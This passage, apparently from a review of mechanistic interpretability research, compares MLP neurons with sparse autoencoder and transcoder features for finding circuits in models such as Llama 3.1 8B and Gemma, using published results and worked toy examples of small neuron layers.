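Lower completeness is better, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, suppose m is 4 for the full model and 1 with every unit set to its average value. If the circuit alone gives 3.7 and the remaining units alone give 1.3, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 and its completeness is 0.1.

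The researchers used two attribution methods, integrated gradients and RelP. Integrated gradients moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, averages the gradient of m over those steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. RelP needs only one gradient computation. It treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers for the given input and takes the gradient of this simpler model, which gives the same output on that input.

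Gradient times input counts a gated neuron's activation about twice, because the activation is roughly a product of two numbers, g and u. If g = 2 and u = 3, the product is 6, but gradient times input gives 6 for each factor, or 12 in total. RelP corrects for this by halving the gradient. The entries of a neuron embedding built from a gated neuron's exact gradient also add up to about twice the activation, but this does not affect cosine distances.

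With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete. That is a tiny fraction of the 458,752 neurons Llama 3.1 8B has at each token (calculated here). The researchers count a neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

Circuits made of MLP outputs, the vectors that MLP layers add to the residual stream, had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute this to neurons having a privileged basis, which the outputs lack. Earlier studies had used the outputs as their neuron baseline, which made neurons look much worse than SAEs.

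With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, but RelP closed that gap. RelP also improved circuits made of residual-stream coordinates, but not circuits made of features from residual-stream SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neurons again came close to the SAEs, and wider SAEs did not give noticeably smaller circuits.

The SAEs had one advantage in this comparison, because a circuit could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a single unit if its attribution score was high enough. One such unit can carry everything the SAE failed to represent at that token, so a small SAE circuit may contain large unexplained parts.

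The comparison with the residual stream is harder to interpret. A neuron circuit leaves attention layers and the tokens' starting vectors intact, because only neurons count as units. A circuit of residual-stream coordinates has to carry everything that passes through the stream, including what attention layers add. The coordinates are also nearly arbitrary, so a single direction for "plural" could be spread over thousands of them. If the researchers had counted that direction as one unit, the circuit might have needed very few units. They compared neurons with the stream's coordinates and SAE features, but not with a direction learned from labelled singular and plural sentences.

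The neurons in a small circuit also need not be monosemantic. A neuron that also responds to chemistry or legal terms can still be useful here, because the paired sentences differ only in grammatical number and those topics never come up. Among the neurons Arora and colleagues examined for the template with "near the cars", one fires positively on plural nouns in several languages. Another fires negatively on plural subjects in English and positively, though less cleanly, on what seem to be plural Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "to be able to".

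To find out which neurons influence each other, the researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. They needed about 100,000 connections between these neurons to reach a faithfulness above 80%, far more than anyone could read.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to work out, in some form, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Other researchers had used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, to trace this question through a different model.

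Arora and colleagues kept the 257 neurons whose attribution exceeded 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The same six categories had appeared in the earlier study.

Each group was tested by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

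The steering results are good evidence that these neurons contribute to the answer, but the group names don't accurately describe all the neurons. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions, and their explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons, or 91% of the circuit.

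They say their main limitation is that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret, and they call for better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically.

### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

Ye and colleagues tested whether many learned features are copies of neurons, which could explain any similarity in their performance. They compared the output weights of the 9,216 neurons in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B with the directions of 16,384 transcoder features. Only 527 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9. For 41% of the neurons, no feature reached 0.3, and for 66% of the features, no neuron did. They took this as evidence that the two sets of units mostly differ.

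Shabalin and Piotrowski found far more overlap, partly because they treated each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation. When the activation is negative, the neuron adds its output weights with the sign flipped, so a feature that matches the neuron's negative side points in the opposite direction to those weights. Ye and colleagues searched for the highest cosine similarity, so they would have missed such a feature.

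Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both match the same neuron. The encoder must be similar to one of the neuron's effective encoders, which are the input directions for positive and negative activations, and the decoder must be similar to the neuron's output weights. The threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Random vectors in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02 (calculated here), so these matches do not arise by chance.

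In 13 publicly available transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, neuron features usually made up a small part of the dictionary but a large part of its activity at about two-thirds of a model's depth. In the smaller-activation transcoders for Gemma 3, they were 5.9% of features and 57.9% of activations in the 1B model, and 37.1% of features and 82.8% of activations in the 27B model. On average, neuron features fired more than ten times as often as other features.

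The claim that they account for over half of late-layer activity depends on the threshold and the choice of layers. With the threshold of 0.7, the average share over the second half of each model ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in 7 of the 13 transcoders. Over the first half, it ranged from 10% to 46%.

Neuron features respond to only some of the contexts that activate the neurons they match. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fired about a third as often as its neuron, probably in the contexts where the neuron activates strongly. Neurons are easiest to interpret in those contexts.

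Finding copies of neurons in a transcoder is not enough to show that neurons are the model's natural features. A transcoder learns to reproduce the sum of what the layer's neurons write, so it can easily reduce its training error by copying a neuron that fires strongly and often, even if that neuron is polysemantic.

Two case studies provide more direct evidence that the copies matter. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neuron features for these neurons in three transcoders, and removing those features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight features that most clearly track position within a line of text each followed a single neuron's behaviour.

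### Features without a matching neuron

The remaining features could be the transcoder's real contribution if they capture structure that single neurons lack. One check is to train a second transcoder from different random starting weights and see whether the features reappear, as Paulo and Belrose did for SAEs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, keeping the 64 most active features at each token. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with similar encoder and decoder weights, again with a threshold of 0.7.

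| Features in the transcoder | Shared by both runs | Neuron features | Shared neuron features | Neuron features as a share of those shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

The last column is calculated here. In the smallest transcoder, 94% of neuron features reappeared in the second run, compared with about 9% of other features. In the largest, the figures were 91% and about 1% (also calculated here). Making the transcoder 32 times larger only about doubled the number of shared features, to 22,000. That is slightly more than the layer's 20,480 neuron units, which count each of its 10,240 neurons once for each sign.

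The result does not hold for all transcoders. JumpReLU transcoders activate every feature that exceeds its own learned threshold, instead of a fixed number of features. One with 262,000 features had about 67,000 that reappeared in a second run but only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 of the stable features, or 80%, were not copies of neurons (calculated here). Most of the publicly available transcoders in the study are of this type, so the abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP is too strong. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge these other stable features in their limitations but don't investigate what they are.

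Some of the instability may come from the training procedure. In a transcoder that keeps a fixed number of features, the encoders of features without a matching neuron stayed close to their random starting weights, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. The encoders of neuron features ended up nearly orthogonal to their starting weights. Starting the encoders at the neurons' input directions instead raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%. The number of features that resemble neurons therefore depends partly on where training starts.

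A second check compares the Jacobians of the MLP layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a matrix showing how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. Each active feature contributes the outer product of its decoder and encoder vectors to the transcoder's Jacobian. If the transcoder computes its output in the same way as the MLP, the two Jacobians should be similar.

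In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, while the other features alone scored about 0.05. Keeping only the strongest neurons usually scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in late layers.

This measure doesn't automatically penalise features that combine neurons, even though the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons. Suppose two neurons are equally active, and their input directions are at right angles, as are their output weights. A feature that copies one neuron has a similarity of 0.71 with the layer's Jacobian, and so does a feature that sums both neurons' input directions and both their output weights (calculated here). The low score of the other features is therefore evidence that most of them do not describe what the layer does locally. The measure covers only small changes to the input, and the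 researchers did not test whether the transcoder and the MLP respond similarly to larger interventions.

They also replaced each MLP layer with its strongest neurons and compared the model's predictions before and after. The replacement did very badly until they trained a linear correction to its output. The predictions were then closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although the transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. But they trained the correction partly to match the original predictions, which gave the neurons an advantage. The correction also has 6.6 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B (calculated here), so the replacement is more than a short list of neurons.

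Transcoders clearly did better than neurons on two-word phrases. The researchers collected 1,500 phrases such as "social security" and looked for units in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that fired on the phrase but not when either word appeared without the other. A classifier using a single neuron had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for a single transcoder feature. With eight neurons, the AUC rose to between 0.98 and 0.99.

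To check whether each chosen unit was about the phrase, they looked at the passage that activated it most strongly. This passage contained the phrase for 75.6% of the chosen transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. Neurons therefore carry information about phrases, as Gurnee and colleagues' earlier study of compound words also found, but a single neuron is not dedicated to one phrase. A researcher reading a neuron's strongest dataset examples would not discover that it helps detect the phrase.

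The transcoder's success also depends on how it was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, features from one type of transcoder matched the phrase in 21.7% of cases and features from a plainer type in only 2.6%, although both types detected the phrases about equally well. Neurons matched in 0.6% of cases. Neurons did much better in Gemma 4 26B-A4B than in the ordinary models. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many small MLPs, and neurons in those MLPs matched in 20.1% of cases.

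The result was reversed for broader properties, such as sentiment and the language of a text. Across the 113 classification tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, the best single neuron scored higher on average than the best single transcoder feature in all eight models, by 0.01 to 0.07. As the phrases show, a unit can score highly when it is only correlated with the property, so this does not establish that the neurons represent those properties cleanly. Transcoders also have an advantage on weaker activations, which are more mixed in neurons.

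### Three neurons and the word "red"

Shabalin and Piotrowski worked through one case in which a transcoder does seem to find a cleaner concept than the neurons. They gave Gemma 3 4B a prompt asking for the translation of "Красное", a Russian word for "red", which the model answers correctly. In layer 22, three polysemantic neurons fire on the Russian word:

| Neuron | Activation on the Russian word | Other inputs that activate it |
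|---|---|---|
| 7405 | 8.00 | Names of colours and the word "color" |
| 5039 | 5.31 | "Red", but also "transparent", "display" and "visible" |
| 10102 | 1.40 | Words that look or sound similar, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy" |

None of the three stands for "red" by itself. Yet "red" is the only thing they have in common, so a unit that requires several of them to fire can identify it. In a simplified version, let each neuron be 1 when it responds to a word and 0 otherwise, and let a new unit add them up, subtract 1.5 and apply ReLU (calculated here):

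| Word | Neuron 7405 | Neuron 5039 | Neuron 10102 | Sum | New unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| transparent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| teddy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A transcoder feature is computed from the MLP layer's input instead of its neurons' activations, but the encoder can combine the neurons' input directions in much the same way. Real activations differ in size, as they do on the Russian word, so the weights would have to prevent one strongly active neuron from activating the feature alone.

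One of the researchers' transcoders has two features, 28197 and 29081, whose strongest examples all contain the word "red" and which don't closely match any single neuron. Their decoders are approximately these combinations of the neurons' output weights:

feature 28197 ≈ 0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405 + 0.15 × neuron 10100 + 0.09 × neuron 4137

feature 29081 ≈ 0.49 × neuron 5039 + 0.40 × neuron 7405 + 0.21 × neuron 10102 + 0.18 × neuron 10100

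Neurons 10100 and 4137 respond to spelling, such as the words "rid" and "rip" or words with an R. The combination of four neurons for feature 28197 has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the real decoder, while neuron 5039 alone has 0.73. For feature 29081, the figures are 0.78 and 0.58. The four neurons account for 72% and 61% of the squared length of the two decoders (calculated here).

The researchers also mapped the 4,096 strongest activations of neuron 5039, placing similar contexts close together. The contexts formed separate groups, including "red", "transparent" and "clear", "display", and "redirect". Different transcoder features fired on different groups. Feature 29081 fired only on "red", while another covered transparency in the sense of openness and fairness. The transcoder separated one polysemantic neuron's inputs by meaning, as neuron embeddings aim to do, but its features involve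 several neurons.

This result comes from one prompt and one transcoder. A publicly available Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer did not have the clean features. Its only relevant features were near-copies of the three neurons, and the copy of neuron 5039 still mixed "red" with "transparent". In the first transcoder, the two clean features both fire on the Russian word, so it has no single unit for "red" either. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the evidence as weak and are unsure whether the model itself represents such features.

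A more general test suggests that many features do depend on a few neurons. When a feature of one transcoder fired, the neuron whose input direction best matched the feature's encoder was among the 128 most active neurons 64% of the time. At least one of the next three best-matching neurons was among them 77% of the time. A given neuron would be among them by chance about 1% of the time.

They also trained a transcoder in which each feature belongs to one neuron and can fire only when that neuron is among the most strongly activated. Each neuron has 16 features for each sign of its activation. This transcoder left 22.1% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 19.5% for an ordinary transcoder with the same number of active features. Subdividing single neurons can therefore reconstruct the output almost as well as an ordinary transcoder, although each feature is free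 to use any direction within the contexts that activate its neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski list other limits. They studied only strong activations on single tokens, mostly in English and mostly in base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters with ordinary MLP layers. They did not run a systematic evaluation with human readers or investigate features that combine dozens or hundreds of neurons.

### Neurons and residual-stream directions

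Neurons and MLP-level dictionaries both describe one layer's computation, so tests comparing them can show whether a transcoder adds anything to that layer's neurons. But many layers write to a direction in the residual stream, so one layer's neurons could match its transcoder perfectly and still describe only a small part of what determines the direction.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs on an MLP layer's output and again found that most features shared between training runs matched single neurons. They did not examine SAEs trained on the residual stream. Fewer features would probably match single neurons there, because the stream combines the outputs of many layers, but this needs testing.

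*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests directions in a model's hidden vectors. The task is to find the part of a hidden vector that holds a particular intermediate quantity, such as the carried digit in an addition. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns one or more directions using a hypothesis about what the model computes. Selecting coordinates of the hidden vector, a strong baseline, came second. Selecting SAE features was no better than selecting coordinates, and was worse than every other method except using the full vector.

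These results favour learned directions over coordinates if the researcher already has a hypothesis to train them on. The "neurons" in this benchmark are coordinates of hidden vectors, so the results do not show that directions are better than MLP neurons.

*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports evidence favouring learned features for studying factual knowledge. SAEs trained on MLP activations did better than principal component analysis, independent component analysis and random directions. These results compare methods for finding directions, though, and a fair comparison with neurons would need to threshold the neurons first, as Ye and colleagues did.

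Another option is to keep the neurons but look for groups that fire together. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses matrix factorisation to describe a layer's activations as sums of a limited number of neuron groups. Each group adds a combination of output weights to the residual stream, so it also defines a direction there. One neuron can belong to several groups. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B, steering with these groups worked better than steering with SAE features in every layer tested. It often worked as well as or better than steering with a difference of means, which needs labelled examples.

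## What each level of analysis can and cannot recover

Tests on real models show which units score higher, but they don't show which facts about a layer a method can recover. A layer of three neurons is small enough to work this out exactly.

### A layer of three neurons

Suppose an MLP layer receives two concepts, A and B. Each has strength 1 when present and 0 when absent, so the layer's input is (1, 0) for A alone and (0, 1) for B alone. The layer has three ReLU neurons without biases. The vectors a and b are orthogonal unit vectors in the residual stream.

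| Neuron | Input weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | a + b |
| 2 | (1, 0) | a − b |
| 3 | (0, 1) | b − a |

When only A is present, neurons 1 and 2 each have an activation of 1 and neuron 3 stays at zero. The layer adds (a + b) + (a − b), which is 2a. When only B is present, neurons 1 and 3 fire and the layer adds 2b. When both are present, neuron 1 has an activation of 2 and the layer adds 2a + 2b. Each concept has its own direction in the output, although neuron 1 contributes to both.

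Neuron 1's embedding is (1, 0) on A and (0, 1) on B. These are a distance of 1 apart, so Foote's procedure puts them in two clusters, which correctly separates the two concepts that activate the neuron. This depends on the concepts lying along the axes, and rotating the input by 45° would merge the clusters. But neuron 1 adds a + b in both cases, so labelling one of its clusters "A" does not describe what the neuron writes.

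The difference matters when someone intervenes. This is what the layer adds to the stream under three interventions (calculated here):

| Concepts present | No intervention | Neuron 1 set to zero | Neuron 1 set to zero only on its A cluster | Direction a removed from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2a | a − b | a − b | 0 |
| B | 2b | b − a | 2b | 2b |
| A and B | 2a + 2b | 0 | 0 or 2a + 2b, depending on the cluster | 2b |

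Setting neuron 1 to zero harms both concepts. When A occurs alone, the signal along a falls by half and the layer also pushes the residual stream away from b. When A and B occur together, the outputs of neurons 2 and 3 cancel so, with neuron 1 off, the layer adds nothing.

Clusters allow a more selective intervention. With the nearest-centre rule of Dreyer and colleagues, a researcher could switch off neuron 1 only on inputs from its A cluster. That preserves B but doesn't remove A, because neuron 2 also writes along a. Removing the direction a from the output removes A and leaves B intact.

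However, the directions do not show that the two concepts share a neuron. A layer with two neurons, one that reads A and writes 2a and one that reads B and writes 2b, gives the same output as the three-neuron layer on every input in the table. A difference of means, a probe or a sparse autoencoder applied to that output therefore could not tell the two layers apart. Only the three-neuron layer has a neuron whose removal harms both concepts, which matters to anyone who wants to prune neurons or edit their weights.

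This blind spot comes from looking only at the layer's output. The neurons' activations are (1, 1, 0) on A and (1, 0, 1) on B, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 because neuron 1 is active in both. An SAE trained on neuron activations, as in Bricken et al., could therefore recover the fact that A and B share a neuron.

### Reading and writing

A neuron has only one output vector, so inputs from different clusters can change the size of its contribution and, in a gated layer, its sign, but not the line it lies along. Clustering by input therefore separates the kinds of input a neuron responds to but leaves its output as mixed as before.

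The net effect of the contribution also depends on the other neurons. In the example, neuron 1 writes b whenever A is present, and only neuron 2 cancels it.

An SAE unit reads through its encoder and writes through its decoder. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared the encoder with the embeddings of all input tokens, and the decoder with the matrix that produces the next-token scores. They counted a unit as having a token-level meaning for its encoder or decoder if the ten best-matching tokens were alike in spelling and in embedding, and the unit's scores were concentrated on few tokens.

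In Llama 3.1 8B, many units in the first layers had such a meaning on the reading side, but almost none did after the first third of the model. On the writing side, the share rose from near zero to more than half in the last layer. Dataset examples may therefore reveal little about a late unit whose clearest property is the word it promotes. In two Gemma 2 models, the shares on both sides changed similarly across the layers. Liu and Deng had expected this because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed and score tokens, and because its SAEs' encoders and decoders point in similar directions.

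Liu and Deng then set units to zero. For units with a clear meaning on the writing side, this changed the score of the best-matching token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for units of similar size without a clear meaning. Some of that gap follows from how the units were selected, since removing a unit whose decoder points towards one token should change that token's score. They note that this intervention is not the right test for the reading side.

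Ablating neuron 1 cannot confirm its feature clusters either, because setting the neuron to zero gives the same result whether its inputs were sorted correctly, wrongly or not at all. A better test would change the neuron's input. If one cluster consists of inputs that reach the neuron through A, removing A from the stream before the layer should lower the neuron's activation on that cluster and leave its activation on the other cluster unchanged.

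### Features spread over several neurons

Foote concedes that neuron embeddings miss features that exist only across several neurons. In the three-neuron layer, for example, no single neuron writes 2a, which appears only when the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 are added. The translation prompt for "red" is a real case in which the concept is only what several mixed neurons have in common.

As future work, Foote suggests measuring which clusters of different neurons fire together, instead of correlating whole neurons, but does not test this. The method could help in the example. If A and B each occur alone on 10% of inputs and never together, the activations of neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of only 0.67, because neuron 1 also fires on B. Counting neuron 1's activations only on inputs in its A cluster raises the correlation to 1 (calculated here). Adding the output weights of neurons whose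 clusters fire together gives 2a and 2b, so the method recovers both directions and shows that they share a neuron.

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* uses matrix factorisation to look for the groups directly. In the example, two groups, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), reproduce the activations exactly. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a paper on erasing knowledge from models, also computes the direction that such a group reads by adding up the neurons' input weights in proportion to their share in the group. Adding up their output weights in the same way gives the direction the group writes.

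The group (1, 1, 0) writes 2a, with nothing else mixed in. It reads the direction (1, 1) + (1, 0) = (2, 1), so B also drives the group, at half the strength of A (calculated here). Grouping neurons by co-activation has separated what they write but not what they read. Clustering does the reverse for a single neuron.

It is harder to say how many features in a real model are spread out like this. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared a random sample of features from a million-unit SAE with every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The paper also inspected the best-matching neurons for some of the features, and the neurons' meanings had almost nothing in common with the features' meanings.

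That result could mean that the feature is spread over many neurons, none of which correlates strongly with it, or that a single polysemantic neuron fires on every occurrence of it and on much else. If a neuron responds equally strongly to 12 equally rare features that never occur together, its correlation with each of them is about 0.29 (calculated here). The neuron's strongest examples would mostly show the 11 other features, so a person comparing it with the SAE feature would see little resemblance. Clustering could recover the feature in the second case but not in the first. Correlating SAE features with single clusters would distinguish the two cases using existing methods.

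Shabalin and Piotrowski tried to make transcoder features into combinations of few neurons by adding a term to the training loss. For each feature, the term finds the four neurons with the most similar weights and rewards the feature for lying close to a weighted sum of them. The term raised the unexplained variance only from 19.5% to 21.3%, but it did not produce the intended combinations. In 57% of the cases where a feature fired, at least one of its second- to fourth-closest neurons was among the most active neurons, down from 77% in the ordinary transcoder. The closest neuron alone was active 71% of the time, up from 64%. The extra term seems to have pulled features towards single neurons.

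### Comparing the two levels

The table compares neuron embeddings with directions in the residual stream. It treats directions found by a difference of means separately from those found by an SAE where the method changes the answer.

| | Neuron embeddings | Directions in the residual stream | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Hours for a small model | Low for a difference of means, high for an SAE | Clustering uses the model's own weights, while an SAE has to learn its weights |
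| Training and labels | Neither | Labels for a difference of means, training for an SAE | The architecture defines the neurons but not the directions |
| Coverage | All MLP neurons, but only on sampled inputs, and no attention outputs | Everything in the stream at one layer, but only labelled properties or features the SAE learned | The stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers |
| Reconstruction error | None, since the products add up exactly to the weighted sum | None for one direction, but an SAE leaves part of every vector unexplained | An SAE replaces the vector with an approximation |
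| Dependence on the axes | Strong | None for a difference of means, little for an SAE | Rotation changes elementwise products but not dot products |
| What one can intervene on | A neuron's activation, on all inputs or on one cluster | The component along a direction, whichever layers wrote it | A neuron has one output vector, and many neurons and heads can write to one direction |

Foote clustered all of GPT-2-small's neurons in a few hours. Shabalin and Piotrowski needed about three hours of GPU time to train one transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and about 300 hours for all their runs on that layer. These figures are for transcoders, but training an SAE on the residual stream is a similar task. Most of the time goes to trying different sizes and settings. Neuron embeddings nearly avoid this step because changing their main setting, the distance threshold, doesn't require running the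 model again.

Neuron embeddings take little compute, but that does not make up for their narrow coverage. Foote's sample leaves out weaker activations, which still add the neuron's output vector to the residual stream. An SAE trained on the stream receives the sum of everything written at a token, including these weak contributions, although it may leave them in its reconstruction error.

"None" for reconstruction error also needs a qualification. The entries of a neuron embedding add up exactly, but a reader never sees all 768 of them. A short description of the clusters is also an approximation, and nobody has measured how much of the neuron's behaviour it loses, whereas an SAE's reconstruction error is measured.

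On the axes, *Scaling Monosemanticity* adds that no coordinate of Claude 3 Sonnet's stream correlated strongly with the SAE features.

### Neuron embeddings in feature coordinates

One can also combine the two levels by using directions as the coordinates for a neuron embedding. An SAE splits the stream vector h into feature terms fᵢdᵢ, a constant offset b₀ and an error ε, so the neuron's weighted sum splits in the same way:

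w · h = f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + w · b₀ + w · ε

Each term fᵢ(w · dᵢ) is feature i's contribution to the neuron's weighted sum. The list of these terms is a neuron embedding with one entry per feature instead of one per coordinate of the stream, and one can cluster these embeddings as before.

Take a neuron for which w · d is 2 for a feature about riverbanks, 1.5 for one about financial banks and 0.1 for one about plural nouns:

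| | Feature activations | Terms | Offset | Error | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | (1, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Text 2 | (0, 2, 3) | (0, 3, 0.3) | 0.1 | −0.2 | 3.2 |

The distance between the two lists of terms is about 0.99, so the texts fall into separate clusters (all calculated here). The plural feature is the most active one in both texts, but it barely affects the distance because the neuron gives it little weight. The terms are labelled, so a reader can see why the texts are in separate clusters, whereas the coordinates of Foote's embedding have no individual meaning.

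Rotating the residual stream, the weights and the feature directions together leaves every product w · dᵢ unchanged, so the clusters no longer depend on the axes. The varying scale factor in layer normalisation doesn't affect the clusters either, because it is a single number for each token and cosine distance doesn't depend on scale.

However, the SAE's errors carry over to this method. Suppose the SAE leaves 10% of a vector's squared length unexplained, and the cosine similarity between h and w is 0.3. If the error points in a random direction in 768 dimensions, w · ε is typically about 4% of the weighted sum. If it points along w, it could account for the whole sum (calculated here). This share is easy to compute for any neuron, and the clusters are only worth interpreting where it is small.

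Adding the error as one more entry does not solve this. If two texts have the terms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an error of 1.5 each, including the error lowers their distance from 1 to 0.31 (calculated here). The method would then merge them, even though their errors may be alike only in size.

Feature absorption causes the opposite mistake, splitting one meaning into two. For example, a neuron might read only the property "starts with L". On "lamp", its input comes through the SAE's general unit for that property. On "lion", the general unit is inactive, and the same input comes through the unit for "lion". The neuron's weighted sum is identical, but the two embeddings are at right angles, so the clustering separates them. An SAE with different starting weights might also split the neuron's inputs differently, so repeating the clustering with several SAEs would show which groups are stable.

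### Published versions of this decomposition

A limited search found no work that clusters the inputs of ordinary MLP neurons by these terms, but several papers use parts of the calculation. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) writes an MLP layer's input as a sparse sum of dictionary features and explains that a neuron's weighted sum then splits into features but its activation does not. If one feature contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron without a bias and another contributes −3, the neuron outputs 0, so whether the first feature has any effect depends on the second.

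He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoided the problem much as RelP does, by treating the nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for each input. This makes the neuron's activation linear in the features. They then traced each feature through the neurons' input weights, the fixed multipliers and the output weights to a feature of the MLP layer's output. Their model was a small, 1.2-million-parameter transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello.

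They add up the contributions of all neurons, since they want links between features. They point out that the calculation is also linear in each neuron's activation, so one can leave the neurons separate. For the three-neuron layer, this gives the amount that each neuron writes along a and b (calculated here):

| | A present: along a | A present: along b | B present: along a | B present: along b |
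|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An analysis of the layer's output can use only the bottom row. The rows above it show that neuron 1 is used for both concepts and that the other two neurons cancel the unwanted half of its output.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoder features instead of neurons as the units that read from the residual stream. An earlier feature's contribution to a later feature's input is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product is the same for every text, so one can examine it without running the model. For one GPT-2-small feature, taking the same kind of product with every token's embedding gave the highest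 scores to pieces of European surnames, such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

Applying this to a neuron would mean listing w · dᵢ for every SAE feature. The list could include a rare feature that never occurs in the sampled text, which clustering dataset examples cannot find. Computing these lists for GPT-2-small takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

Many features will overlap with a neuron's weights by chance. To filter these out, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, keep only feature connections at least three standard deviations from the average. Among 24,576 unrelated directions, about 33 would pass on the positive side by chance (calculated here), so they also run the model on the candidate tokens and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

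*Circuit Insights* also describes the published method closest to a neuron embedding in feature coordinates. For each transcoder feature, Golimblevskaia and colleagues sample 100 activating inputs across the full range of activation strengths. They record which earlier features and attention heads contributed significantly to each activation and drop contributors that appear in too few inputs. They then cluster the inputs, using a distance based on the share of remaining contributors that two inputs have in common.

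The method can separate inputs by earlier words because it counts attention heads as contributors, along with how far back in the text they looked. Foote's version uses only what has already reached the active token. But counting shared contributors ignores the size of each contribution. If two inputs each get 3 from the same feature and 0.2 from a minor feature the other lacks, they share only one of their three contributors, yet the cosine similarity of their contributions is above 0.99 (calculated here).

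The coordinates do not have to come from an SAE. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) split a neuron's weighted sum into the contributions of all earlier neurons, the attention outputs and the token's starting vector, just as one can split the score along a direction. The split requires no training, has no reconstruction error and does not depend on the stream's axes.

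One test of how many contributions matter keeps only the components whose contributions vary most over a text collection and replaces the other contributions with their averages. Keeping the top 5% of components was enough to separate a neuron's active tokens from its inactive ones with an AUC above 0.9 in most layers of four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Keeping a random 25% gave an AUC of about 0.7 to 0.86.

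A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2-small has about 43,000 components before it, so 5% is still about 2,150 components (calculated here). Fewer matter on any single text, since most neurons are inactive at a given token. The experiment also does not test whether these contributions sort a neuron's inputs well, and polysemantic earlier neurons would make that sorting harder.
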